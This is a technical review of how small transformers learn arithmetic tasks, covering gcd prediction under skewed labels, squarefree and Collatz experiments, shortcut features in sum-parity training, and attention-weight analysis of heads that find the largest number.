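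The largest improvement in base 10 came from changing the sizes of the two input numbers, or operands. With log-uniform operands, one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones, and both numbers are below 100 in 11% of pairs. The base-10 model went from 13 to 48 correct gcds, and its accuracy on natural pairs rose from 84.7% to 97.6%. The model with the most correct gcds, in base 2401, reached 73. According to Charton, log-uniform operands leave the distribution of gcds unchanged. Skewed labels therefore can't be the only reason that the original base-10 model never learned to test for 3. Charton suggests that models memorise small examples and that this helps them with harder ones.

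| Training pairs | Correct gcds, base 10 | Most correct gcds, any base |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 13 | 38 |
| Log-uniform gcds | 14 | 62 |
| Log-uniform operands | 48 | 73 |
| Log-uniform operands and gcds | 65 | 91 |
| Uniform gcds | 17 | 99 |

Combining log-uniform operands with log-uniform gcds gave between 87 and 91 correct gcds in every base above 1000. This slightly lowered accuracy on natural pairs, for example from 99.1% to 97.9% in base 1000, because the model saw fewer of the common kinds of pair. A flatter distribution, proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, raised the best result to 92.

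With the combination in base 2, the model got 17 gcds right but scored only 16.5% on natural pairs because it failed on pairs with gcd 1. Charton attributes this to a lack of examples, but the way the model writes its answers may also matter. Among odd gcds up to 100 in the log-uniform distribution, 34.0% are equal to 1, and 34.4% have a binary form that starts with 10. A model that had determined only that the gcd was odd, and chose the most likely digit at each step, would write a 0 after the first digit instead of stopping, even though 1 is the most common answer.

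Repeating training examples can also help models learn rare gcds without making those gcds more common. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained base-1000 models on about a billion examples. Models that saw a new pair every time got 27 gcds right on average, while models trained on 25 million pairs, each seen about 42 times, got 62 right. In another experiment, a quarter of the training examples came from a fixed random set of 50,000 pairs and the rest from a pool of 100 million. These models averaged 69 correct gcds. Choosing the repeated pairs so that their gcds were uniformly distributed lowered the average to 56.

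Charton and Kempe also trained models to multiply two numbers modulo 67, where the labels are nearly balanced. The answer 0 occurs about 3% of the time and every other answer about 1.5%. Models trained without repeated examples failed to learn the task and always answered 0. A small difference in frequency is enough to determine a model's default answer when it has learned nothing else about the task.

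### When every gcd is equally common

If a model's default answers come from the skew, removing the skew should leave its groups intact but make its choice within each group arbitrary. Charton tested this by training base-10 models on pairs whose gcds were uniformly distributed from 1 to 100. The default group then contained 40 equally common answers. The table shows one model's most frequent answers over five consecutive epochs.

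| Gcd of the pair | Epoch 266 | Epoch 267 | Epoch 268 | Epoch 269 | Epoch 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17 or 19 | 1 | 19 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| 2, 6, 14 or 18 | 2 | 66 | 26 | 62 | 66 |
| 4 or 12 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 4 |
| 5 or 15 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

The groups match those learned by models trained on natural pairs, and each answer belongs to the right group. But the answer chosen within a group changes from epoch to epoch. At epoch 267, inputs in the default group got two different answers, 19 and 11.

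Accuracy on natural pairs fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268, mainly because the model stopped answering 1 when the gcd was 1. The number of correct gcds barely changed, since the model still got about one right per group, and the loss was also flat. The best prediction for the default group gives each of its 40 answers a probability of 2.5%, for a loss of $\ln 40=3.69$ nats, and tiny changes in the weights can make a different answer the most likely one while barely changing the loss.

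The same reasoning explains why log-uniform gcds didn't produce this instability in base 10. In that distribution, a gcd of 1 still makes up about 40% of the default group, three times the share of a gcd of 3. The default answer needs to be clearly more common than any other, but it doesn't need to be correct for most of the group.

A base-1000 model trained on uniform gcds went further, learning to test for divisibility by 11, then 3, then 7. The information formula doesn't explain this order, since a test for 3 gives more information than a test for 11 in this distribution too. By epoch 400, the model was giving 18 different answers to pairs with gcd 1, none of them 1. It then began to learn individual gcds, starting with the largest, which belonged to the smallest groups. By epoch 740, it had 95 of the 100 gcds right.

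The model did worst on the smallest gcds, getting 43% of pairs right for a gcd of 1, 74% for 2 and 85% for 3. Even with every other pair right, it would have scored only about 60% on natural pairs, slightly less than a model that always answers 1.

### A sieve or a heuristic?

Charton describes the learned method as a sieve. Whenever a model learns a new prime, it splits every existing group into multiples and non-multiples of that prime, and Charton expects that the model would eventually learn all the gcds this way. There is good evidence for the splitting. Nearly all the answers follow the rules, models usually learn new primes in roughly increasing order, and the same base-10 groups appear whether the distribution of gcds is skewed or uniform.

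When the base-10 model answers 20, it has determined only that the gcd is 20 times some number without a factor of 2 or 5, and that number need not be 1. In the uniform experiment, the model answered 60 for pairs with a gcd of 20 at epoch 267, then 20 again at epoch 268. So even its correct answers depend partly on the skew in the label distribution.

The model's method combines divisibility tests that are nearly always right with a heuristic that picks the most common answer consistent with them. One could also call the method an algorithm for pairs whose gcd is a learned product, but this is less informative because a user would have to work out the gcd to identify those pairs.

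Further training could make the heuristic matter less, as Charton expects, but the benefit of learning each new prime shrinks quickly as the primes get larger. On natural pairs, testing whether both numbers are divisible by 29 lowers the loss by 0.009 nats, and the same test for 97 lowers it by 0.001. The best models trained with log-uniform operands and natural gcds had learned the primes up to 23 and answered 1 when the gcd was any larger prime below 100.

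### Squarefree numbers

In the gcd task, each new test makes the answer correct for every input in some groups. Models can also stop at groups that do not determine the answer. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, trained four-layer transformers to recognise squarefree numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. The number 30 is squarefree, while 12 is not because it is divisible by 4. A random integer is squarefree with probability $6/\pi^2$, or 60.8%, which is also the probability that two random integers have a gcd of 1.

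The models received each number as a list of its remainders after division by the first 100 primes. These remainders determine the number exactly, but they don't directly show whether it is divisible by the square of a prime. For example, the remainder after division by 2 shows whether a number is even, but not whether it is divisible by 4.

The best model was right 70.64% of the time, but it probably wasn't reconstructing the number from its remainders, as this accuracy at first suggested it might be. Lowry-Duda trained similar models to find the remainder after division by 4, or to say whether the number was in the upper half of its range, and they failed. A model that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 still reached 70.1%.

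Odd numbers are squarefree 81.1% of the time and even numbers only 40.5% of the time, so guessing that odd numbers are squarefree and even numbers are not is right in 70.3% of cases. Lowry-Duda calculated that using divisibility by the first 25 primes would raise the accuracy only to 70.34%.

The extra primes add so little accuracy because they rarely change the most common answer in a group. An even number with no other small prime factor is still slightly more likely than not to be divisible by a square. For odd numbers, the most common answer changes only when several small primes divide the number. Odd numbers divisible by 3, 5 and 7 are one example, and they make up one integer in 210.

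The best model departed from the parity rule, though. The rule would correctly classify 67% of squarefree numbers and 76% of the others, whereas the model correctly classified 78% and 59%. This is probably because almost exactly half of even numbers with no other small prime factor are squarefree, so answering "squarefree" for many of them changes which numbers the model gets right but barely affects its accuracy.

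Lowry-Duda also trained models on the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree and otherwise 1 or −1, depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. The models reached 51% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. They did this by separating likely squarefree numbers from the rest, but their choice between 1 and −1 was no better than chance and varied during training. Among odd numbers, 1 and −1 are each correct about 40.5% of the time, so the most common answers are again tied and neither is a stable default.

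Lowry-Duda concluded that looking for a way to compute the function had been misleading, because the models were only predicting its values. "Squarefree" is the more common label, and the parity shortcut identifies which numbers are more likely to be exceptions.

### Collatz sequences

Default behaviour can also appear when almost no answer occurs twice. In a Collatz sequence, an even number $n$ is followed by $n/2$ and an odd number by $(3n+1)/2$. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained models to predict the result of multiple steps at once. Given an odd number, the model has to apply the odd rule until the result is even, then halve until the result is odd again. From 7, three upward steps give 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives the correct answer, 13.

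The first 50 million odd numbers have 23.5 million different answers, so the most common answer is not a useful default guess. The skew is in the type of calculation required. The combination of $k$ upward steps and $k'$ halvings occurs with probability $2^{-(k+k')}$, so a quarter of inputs need one of each.

In 56 bases, the models learned these combinations one at a time, starting with the most common. Accuracy jumped between the same levels in every base, from 25% to about 37%, 55% and 71%. Each level is the total frequency of the combinations learned so far. The best models, in bases 24 and 32, reached 99.7% accuracy.

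The errors were just as regular. A base-27 model correctly handled numbers that needed one upward step and up to three halvings. When a number needed one upward step and more than three halvings, the model nearly always halved only three times, so its answer was too large by a factor of exactly 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2. Half of the inputs that need at least three halvings need exactly three, so the model was using the most common procedure for the group, just as the gcd models use the most common answer. Charton and Narayanan make this comparison themselves and describe gcd as the simpler case, in which each group has one output value.

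They also trained models to output only the two step counts, which removes the arithmetic but leaves heavily skewed labels. Most even-base models did worse than on the full task, and odd-base models always answered one for both counts, which is right 25% of the time. Charton and Narayanan suggest that models have trouble abandoning this answer because it gets at least one count right in 75% of examples. The outputs also differ greatly from those of the full task, so skewed labels may not be the only cause of the failure.

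Balancing the training data gave the opposite result from the gcd task. With the number of upward steps uniform from 1 to 16, nearly every odd-base model scored close to zero on natural inputs, including the base-9 model, which had reached 83% with natural training data. Most even-base models still learned but often did slightly worse. Charton and Narayanan conclude that odd-base models need the natural skew to begin the usual sequence of learning. One reason may be that every model in the original experiments first learned the combination of one upward step and one halving, and balancing cuts that combination's share of the training examples from 25% to about 3%.

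## When an easy feature usually agrees with the answer: sum parity and the largest number

The gcd models took their default answers from a skewed label prior. Sum parity has balanced labels, so any shortcut has to come from the input. Chou and Hoang varied how often one such shortcut, the parity of the largest number, agrees with the parity of the sum. As the shortcut became more reliable, their smallest models learned the true rule less often, but their two-layer models learned it more often. Among the two-layer models with two heads per layer, none learned the true rule when the shortcut was useless, and 77% did when it was right 90% of the time.

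### The training lists and the two test sets

Each example is again a list of five integers from 0 to 19. The list 7, 2, 12, 4, 4, for instance, has an odd sum but an even largest number. The ratio $r$ is the share of the 16,384 training lists on which the shortcut and the correct answer agree. Chou and Hoang used ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.5, the shortcut is as useless as in random lists. At 0.9, it gives the wrong answer on about 1,640 of the training lists.

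Each model was tested on two held-out sets, an agreement set where the shortcut is always right and a contradiction set where it is always wrong. A model that uses only the shortcut scores 100% on the agreement set and 0% on the contradiction set, while a model that guesses scores about 50% on both. Only a model that computes the parity of the sum can score 100% on both.

The models were transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer. Chou and Hoang trained each kind with 30 random seeds at each ratio, for 15,000 epochs. They used a weight decay of 0.1 and repeated the experiments at 0.4. Weight decay continually pulls the weights towards zero. A model counted as generalising if it scored 100% on the contradiction set at any logged epoch, even if it did worse later.

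The true rule is much more sensitive to the input than the shortcut. Adding 1 to any number in the list flips the parity of the sum, but it flips the parity of the largest number only if the changed number was the largest. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long enough inputs, even tiny changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity cause a high loss, which helps explain why training rarely finds such solutions. The theorem has little direct bearing on inputs as short as five numbers, but *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers preferred less sensitive functions more strongly than recurrent networks did.

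### More agreement helped the two-layer models

The table shows how many of the 30 seeds generalised at a weight decay of 0.1. Chou and Hoang tried a second shortcut, the parity of the first number in the list.

| Model | Largest number, $r=0.5$ | $0.7$ | $0.9$ | First number, $r=0.5$ | $0.7$ | $0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
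| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 13 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 23 |

When the largest number was the shortcut, the success rate of the two-layer, two-head models rose from 0% to 43% to 77%, while that of the one-layer, one-head models fell from 33% to 7% to 0%. The rise in the two-layer models is well supported because it appears with one head or two, with either shortcut, and mostly at the higher weight decay, where the two-head models generalised in 3%, 57% and 70% of seeds.

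There is less evidence that agreement harms one-layer models. Those with two heads rarely generalised at any ratio. Those with one head never generalised at the higher weight decay, so the shortcut could not lower their success rate. When the shortcut was the first number, one-layer models did best at a ratio of 0.7 and almost always failed at 0.5 and 0.9.

The one-layer models were large enough to represent the true rule, since 10 of the smallest found it at $r=0.5$. A single layer can compute the rule if, for example, a head spreads its attention evenly over the numbers and copies only whether each is odd. The last position then holds the share of odd numbers, and the model only has to separate counts of 1, 3 and 5 from counts of 0, 2 and 4. Depth changes how likely training is to reach a solution.

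At $r=0.9$, the models learned the shortcut almost immediately. By the first logged epoch, accuracy was nearly perfect on the agreement set and close to zero, far below chance, on the contradiction set. Most one-layer models stayed in this state. In the two-layer models that generalised, accuracy on the contradiction set later rose to 100%. The rise began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training. These models kept their accuracy on the agreement set during the rise, apart from brief dips in a few seeds.

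### Three possible answers

Chou and Hoang then replaced parity with the remainder after division by 3. The model had to output the remainder of the sum, and the shortcut was the remainder of either the first or the largest number. With three possible answers, a useless shortcut matches the correct answer a third of the time, so agreement can be above or below chance. The table again gives successes out of 30.

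| Model | First number, $r=0.15$ | $0.33$ | $0.50$ | Largest number, $r=0.15$ | $0.33$ | $0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 7 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 25 | 0 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 28 | 0 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

When the shortcut was the first number, no two-layer model generalised at a ratio of 0.33, but 80% to 93% did at the other two ratios. A shortcut that agreed with the answer less often than chance helped as much as one that agreed more often. A ratio of 0.5 prevented nearly all two-layer models from learning sum parity but helped them learn to find the largest number, because 0.5 is chance with two possible answers and well above chance with three.

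The results were much weaker when the shortcut was the largest number, and extra depth didn't help. The smallest model generalised in 15 of 30 seeds at $r=0.50$, while no two-layer model did so in more than 8 of 30. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal. They conclude that the effect of the ratio appears in all four tasks but the benefit of depth does not.

### The proposed mechanism

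Chou and Hoang suggest that a saturated shortcut helps a model find the true rule. A shortcut is saturated when the model relies on it so confidently that the examples it explains produce very little gradient. The explanation has four steps:

1. The model learns the shortcut, because it is easy and usually right.
2. Lists that agree with the shortcut now have a low loss and produce little gradient.
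3. The few lists that contradict it have a high loss, so each of them produces a large gradient.
4. A model with spare capacity responds by building a second computation that also handles the contradicting lists.

A short calculation shows how large the imbalance between the two kinds of list should be. As with the groups in the gcd task, a model that uses only the shortcut has the lowest loss when its probabilities match the answer frequencies, so it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of $r$. The gradient on the logits then has size $1-r$ for a list that agrees with the shortcut and $r$ for a list that contradicts it. The ratio between them is

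$$\frac{r}{1-r},$$

which is 9 when $r=0.9$ and 1 when $r=0.5$. The same optimum appears as a lemma in the work of Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, who write it as a logit difference of $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, or about 2.2 at $r=0.9$.

Chou and Hoang measured the ratio by dividing the size of the gradient on the contradiction set by its size on the agreement set. At $r=0.9$, it was 8.8 in one-layer, one-head models and 10.6 in one-layer, two-head models, close to the predicted 9. It averaged 16.8 in two-layer, two-head models and 26.7 in two-layer, one-head models, but a few extreme seeds raised the latter average, and the median for those models was 12.1. In two-layer, two-head models at $r=0.5$, the ratio was 0.99. Chou and Hoang treat 9 as a floor and suggest that the two-layer models exceed it because their reorganisation suppresses the shortcut's gradient further.

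They also measured whether the two gradients point in the same direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The value should be strongly negative for a model that relies only on the shortcut, because training on the agreeing lists raises its confidence in the shortcut and training on the contradicting lists lowers it. They counted this conflict as resolved once the similarity rose above −0.1. The early conflict also resolved at $r=0.5$, but those models still failed, which Chou and Hoang attribute to the lack of a large gradient from either group. In discussing the remainder tasks, however, they say the conflict persists at the chance ratio, so the explanation for the balanced case is not settled.

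In this account, depth matters because a two-layer model can keep the shortcut in one layer while the other learns the true rule. In a one-layer model, the two computations compete for the same weights, and 90% of the examples support the shortcut. The remainder task in which the smallest model did best is a clear exception.

### Inside the trained models

Chou and Hoang looked for the shortcut in the attention weights. They gave each model one fixed list from each test set, recorded how the last position divided its attention, and averaged over all heads and layers. At $r=0.9$, the trapped one-layer, one-head models put 0.987 of their attention on the largest number at the end of training. The two-layer, two-head models that had generalised put 0.224 on it, compared with 0.623 for those that had not. Evenly spread attention would put 0.20 on each of the five numbers. At $r=0.5$, the same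 architecture put only 0.078 on the largest number, so it never formed the shortcut.

The QK circuits showed the same pattern. Chou and Hoang measured the rank correlation between a head's attention scores and the sizes of the numbers. This correlation is 1 when larger numbers always receive higher scores.

| Model | Highest rank correlation | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head, $r=0.9$, trapped | 0.987 | 0.971 |
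| 2 layers, 2 heads, $r=0.9$, generalised | 0.979 | 0.682 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads, $r=0.5$, failed | 0.295 | 0.217 |

Both kinds of model at $r=0.9$ learned to rank numbers by size, but only the ones that generalised partly gave this up.

Chou and Hoang measured how well the OV circuits' output for each number separated odd numbers from even ones. With ten odd and ten even values, the highest possible score is 0.867. In the two-layer models that generalised, the score rose from 0.800 when the shortcut was strongest to 0.864 when the models first reached 100% on the contradiction set. In the trapped models, it fell from 0.741 to 0.628.

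The rise to 0.864 is less informative than it looks, because the shortcut also requires the OV circuit to read parity. A model that attends to the largest number still has to determine whether that number is odd. The true rule requires the parity of every number, while the shortcut rarely requires it for small numbers, because the largest of the five is below 10 in only 3% of random lists. This partial overlap could explain both the fairly high score under the shortcut and the small increase afterwards. The models changed more in where they attended.

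The ablation results come from the task in which the shortcut is the first number. Removing attention from a trapped one-layer, one-head model at $r=0.9$ raised its accuracy on the contradiction set by 42 percentage points. The same ablation in a two-layer, two-head model that had generalised lowered accuracy by 28 points, with a standard deviation of 30. The increase in the trapped model shows that the shortcut depended on attention, but it doesn't show that the model had learned anything about the sum. A trapped model starts near 0% on this set, so any damage that turns its answers into guesses will raise its accuracy to nearly 50%.

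Chou and Hoang also searched for heads that contribute to performance on both kinds of list. They set each head's output to zero, and separately replaced it with the head's output on a list from the other test set, a technique called activation patching. They called a head robust if zeroing it hurt accuracy on both sets and patching worked in both directions. At $r=0.9$, two-layer models first developed a clearly robust head at epoch 960 on average with two heads per layer, and at epoch 3,226 with one. They suggest that one head handles the shortcut early, so the other can learn the true rule.

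A robust head doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise, however. At $r=0.5$, 23 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models formed one, and none of them generalised. The internal measurements are also correlational. Chou and Hoang saw attention move away from the largest number in models that generalised, but they did not test whether forcing it away would make a model generalise.

### Do the contradicting lists dominate?

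A contradicting list produces about nine times as much gradient as an agreeing one at $r=0.9$, but there are also nine times as many agreeing lists. For a model at the best shortcut-only solution, the two groups contribute equally:

$$0.9\times0.1 = 0.1\times0.9 = 0.09.$$

The groups' gradients must balance at the optimum, because the shortcut's overall gradient is zero there. Chou and Hoang averaged the gradient separately over each test set, so their ratios compare typical examples rather than whole groups. Dividing the ratios by 9 gives a rough estimate of how the groups compare in training.

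| Model at $r=0.9$ | Ratio per example | Ratio for the whole groups | Seeds that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 8.8 | 1.0 | 0 of 30 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10.6 | 1.2 | 1 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 16.8 | 1.9 | 23 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 1 head (median) | 12.1 | 1.3 | 16 of 30 |

The two-layer models still exceed an even balance, but by much less than "nine to one" suggests. The excess is also ambiguous because Chou and Hoang computed these gradients on held-out lists. If a model memorised the 1,640 training lists that contradict the shortcut, it could become more than 90% confident in the shortcut on every other list. That would raise the measured ratio without bringing the model any closer to the true rule.

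The overall push towards the true rule should in fact get weaker as the shortcut improves. Both kinds of list favour the true rule, which is right on all of them. For a model that uses only the shortcut, their gradients along that direction add up to $2r(1-r)$, compared with $0.5$ for a model that has learned nothing. The push therefore shrinks by a factor of

$$4r(1-r),$$

which is 0.36 at $r=0.9$. Qiu and colleagues derived this factor for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut and the rest has learned nothing yet. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) draws a similar conclusion from the same starting point as Chou and Hoang. Once a model can explain most examples with one feature, those examples provide little gradient for learning any other.

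Experiments by Qiu and colleagues match their calculation. They trained fully connected networks with 100 hidden neurons on lists of bits, using new examples throughout. The label was the parity of one group of bits, and the shortcut was the parity of a smaller, separate group. The networks learned the true parity more slowly when the shortcut agreed with it more often. The slowdown was small up to a certain level of agreement and then grew sharply, but the networks eventually learned the true parity even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time.

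The remainder tasks are also hard to explain by saturation. At $r=0.50$, a shortcut-only model does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 50%, which leaves a substantial loss on both agreeing and contradicting lists. At $r=0.15$, the shortcut's answer is usually wrong, so the model does best by giving the other two answers 42.5% each. Neither group of lists comes close to saturation, yet most of the two-layer models generalised at both ratios when the shortcut was the first number.

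### What the shortcut could teach a model

The shortcut may help for a simpler reason: it helps the model learn which numbers are odd. The network starts with 20 unrelated tokens and no indication that 7 and 13 are both odd. In random lists, the parity of any one number is independent of the parity of the sum, so separating odd tokens from even ones would do little to reduce the loss early in training. At $r=0.9$, the largest number has the same parity as the sum 90% of the time, and a number picked at random from the list matches it about 58% of the time. The model can therefore learn which tokens are odd, which the true rule also requires, before it learns to combine them.

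This is an inference, but several of the results fit it. In the successful two-layer models at $r=0.9$, the OV circuits already separated odd from even numbers with a score of 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest. The failed models at $r=0.5$ never had a strong shortcut and scored 0.29. The explanation also accounts for the remainder tasks, because a shortcut that agrees with the answer less often than chance still carries information. If the contradicting answers are evenly split, the first number provides 0.087 nats of information about the answer at $r=0.15$, 0.059 at $r=0.50$ and none at $r=1/3$.

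It could also explain why Qiu and colleagues got the opposite result. Their shortcut and their true rule used separate bits, so learning the shortcut taught the network nothing about the bits it needed for the true rule. In Chou and Hoang's task, the shortcut is part of the same sum. The two experiments differ in other ways, including architecture and the use of new examples throughout training.

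Research on curriculum learning, in which a model sees easier or differently distributed examples first, provides some theoretical support. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) starts training on inputs in which most bits have the same value. From these inputs, the network can learn which bits the parity depends on, but it needs more evenly mixed inputs to learn the full function. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) proved that a two-layer network that sees such inputs first can learn parities that fully connected networks can't learn in the same number of steps from randomly ordered examples.

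Learning which numbers are odd doesn't explain why the one-layer models fail at $r=0.9$, since their OV circuits also separate odd from even numbers fairly well. The reason may still be competition between the two computations, as Chou and Hoang propose. One could test the explanations by training new models at $r=0.5$, starting from token embeddings taken from models that know only the shortcut. If the main benefit is learning which numbers are odd, these models should generalise much more often than usual, even though no shortcut saturates.

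### Did the balanced models memorise their training lists?

At $r=0.5$, neither the shortcut nor the answer frequencies help, so a model can lower its training loss substantially only by learning something close to the true rule or by memorising. Memorising is feasible because there are 16,384 training lists, 0.5% of the 3.2 million possible, and the model trains on each up to 15,000 times. A model that memorised them all would have almost no training loss left, so learning the true rule would barely lower it further.

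*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this kind of trap in a simple classifier whose inputs contained a true feature and an easier shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. When nothing in the inputs identified individual examples, the classifier learned the shortcut first and then switched to the true feature. When the inputs also contained random noise that made each example recognisable, the classifier memorised the exceptions to the shortcut and kept using it.

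Whether this happened in Chou and Hoang's balanced models can only be inferred, but some of their results suggest that it did. The smallest models did best at $r=0.5$, with 10 successes compared with none for the largest, as we would expect if the larger models had more room to memorise. When they used only the integers from 0 to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head models generalised at $r=0.5$. There are only 161,051 such lists, so a training set of the same size would cover about 10% of them. Chou and Hoang instead interpret this result as a sign that the task is easier.

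Other results are harder to explain by memorisation. At $r=0.9$, a model that uses the shortcut has only about 1,640 exceptions to memorise, which should make the trap described by Bayat and colleagues more likely, but most two-layer models escaped it. Stronger weight decay usually discourages memorisation, yet with weight decay of 0.4, only one of the 30 two-layer, two-head models generalised at $r=0.5$.

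The balanced models might also have failed to fit their training data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers on parities of long strings of bits and found that larger training sets could make the models do worse within a fixed number of steps. The models' accuracy on the training data stayed low too, so the problem was slow learning rather than memorisation. Chou and Hoang trained their models for much longer, with up to 15,000 passes over each list, compared with about 320 in one of Paren's schedules.

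A set of 16,384 examples can be enough to learn a parity. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer fully connected network on that many examples of the parity of six bits out of 20. The network learned it in 1,500 steps, but needed more than 2,000 when trained on all of the roughly one million possible inputs.

Training accuracy would help separate these possibilities. A balanced model that has memorised its lists should score close to 100% on them, while one that has learned nothing should score near 50%. Training on new lists at every step would rule out memorisation.

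### Successes that did not last

Because a model counts as generalising if it reaches 100% on the contradiction set once, the success rates are a poor guide to its final performance. At the higher weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models generalised at $r=0.9$, but 15 of them soon fell back to nearly the same performance as the shortcut. The other six, 20% of the 30, settled on the true rule. Some models regressed at the lower weight decay too. When the two-layer models at $r=0.9$ first generalised, 96% to 100% of their heads met the test for contributing to both kinds of list, but by the end of training only 63% to 67% did.

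A high score on the contradiction set is still meaningful while it lasts, because a model relying on the shortcut would get every list wrong. Chou and Hoang compare the relapses to slingshots, which *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes as late cycles in training with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports a similar late collapse in a fully connected network trained on images of digits, but that collapse was worse without weight decay. The cause of the relapses in the parity models is therefore unclear.

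The results also don't show that practitioners should leave shortcuts in their training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that large models made fewer errors on the minority group when trained on fewer majority-group examples. Chou and Hoang's balanced condition resembles the goal of that method, but they did not test the method or any other correction for a shortcut. Discarding agreeing lists from the $r=0.9$ training set until the two groups were equal would leave only about 3,300 lists, far fewer than the 16,384 balanced lists their two-layer models failed when trained on.

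## What attention patterns show

Chou and Hoang measured attention in their parity models on particular lists. In a one-layer model without an MLP, one can also calculate from the weights how a head will treat every list. For a head that finds the largest number, this calculation shows how selective the head needs to be and which lists are likely to make it fail.

### Two tables from the weights

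Let $a$ be the token at the last position, where the model gives its answer, and let $b$ be a token that the head could attend to. Write $P_{\text{last}}$ for the vector that marks the last position and $\bar P$ for the average position vector. The QK score of $b$ is

$$S(a,b)=\frac{(E_a+P_{\text{last}})\,QK^{T}(E_b+\bar P)^{T}}{\sqrt d},$$

and the amount that $b$ would add to the logit of answer $j$, if it received all the attention, is

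$$C(b,j)=\left[(E_b+\bar P)\,VOU\right]_j.$$

These two tables leave out the effect of a token's position in the list. Wu shows that the exact score is an entry from the token table plus an entry from a separate table for positions. When Gross and colleagues set the position part of the scores to zero in their models, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so the order of the list hardly mattered.

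In a head that finds the maximum, the rows of the QK table look much the same, because the score depends on the attended token and barely on the token at the last position. Gross and colleagues confirmed this with singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. The strongest pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, was nearly constant across rows and increased at every step across columns. In the OV table, copying appears as large entries on the diagonal, where the attended number and the answer are the same.

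Researchers have also used tables like these to prove lower bounds on accuracy, first for models that find the maximum and later for models that do modular addition, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes.

### How large a score gap is enough

The hardest lists for such a head have one copy of the largest digit and four copies of the digit just below it, such as 9, 8, 8, 8, 8. If the score of 9 is higher than the score of 8 by a gap $g$, the 9 receives the weight

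$$w=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+4}.$$

This is 0.40 for a gap of 1 and 0.83 for a gap of 3. Suppose the head copies all digits equally strongly, so that a digit with full attention raises its own logit by $c$. The logit of 9 then differs from the logit of 8 by

$$c\,w-c\,(1-w)=c\,\frac{e^{g}-4}{e^{g}+4}.$$

With four 8s and one 9 in the input, the model answers 9 only if the 9's attention score exceeds each 8's by more than $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. At a gap of 1, the four 8s together receive more attention than the 9, and the model answers 8. Stronger copying doesn't help, because it multiplies the contributions of the 8s and the 9 equally.

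For a list of $k$ numbers, the required gap is $\ln(k-1)$. The models of Gross and colleagues take four numbers, so they need a gap of 1.10. Their average gap was 1.236, which would be too small for a list of five. At that average, a number competing with three copies of its lower neighbour gets 53% of the attention and wins by only about 1.5 logits, compared with 18 in the earlier example of 3, 8, 1, 6, 2.

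Ordinary training and testing provide little information about these lists. Gross and colleagues trained each model on 384,000 random lists, of which only about six would have had this form. They also trained models on lists of 20 numbers, and these models averaged 99.5% accuracy. One number competing with 19 copies of its neighbour would need a gap of 2.94, but random lists of 20 essentially never have this form, so a model can reach this accuracy without such a gap.

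With two numbers, the required gap is $\ln 1=0$, so any positive gap is enough. Even so, Thaker found in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers* that accuracy levelled off at around 96% on held-out lists of two or three numbers. The printed errors involved numbers close in value, such as 53 and 54 or 7 and 6. In one failure the head divided its attention between both numbers, so the gap was probably near zero and small differences in copying strength decided the answer. These few errors fall at both ends of the range, so they aren't evidence of an effect from skewed labels.

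### What skewed labels predict

Training has a reason to widen a gap only if the training lists include cases where it matters. The gap between $m$ and $m-1$ matters most when these are the two largest different digits in the list, which is true of

$$(m+1)^5-2m^5+(m-1)^5$$

of the 100,000 lists of five digits. This comes to 14,670 lists for 9 and 8 but only 30 for 1 and 0.

The first updates to the attention scores should have a similar bias. An untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly, and attending more to a digit helps if that digit is the answer. A 9 is always the answer when it is present, an 8 is the answer in 64% of the lists that contain one, and a 1 or a 0 is almost never the answer. Early updates should therefore clearly separate 9 from 8 but barely separate 1 from 0.

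| Neighbouring digits | Lists in which they are the two largest | Chance that each is the answer when present | Errors for the larger answer if every gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 14.7% | 100% and 64% | 0.4% |
| 7 and 6 | 6.9% | 39% and 22% | 0.8% |
| 5 and 4 | 2.6% | 11% and 5% | 1.8% |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6% | 1.9% and 0.5% | 5.8% |
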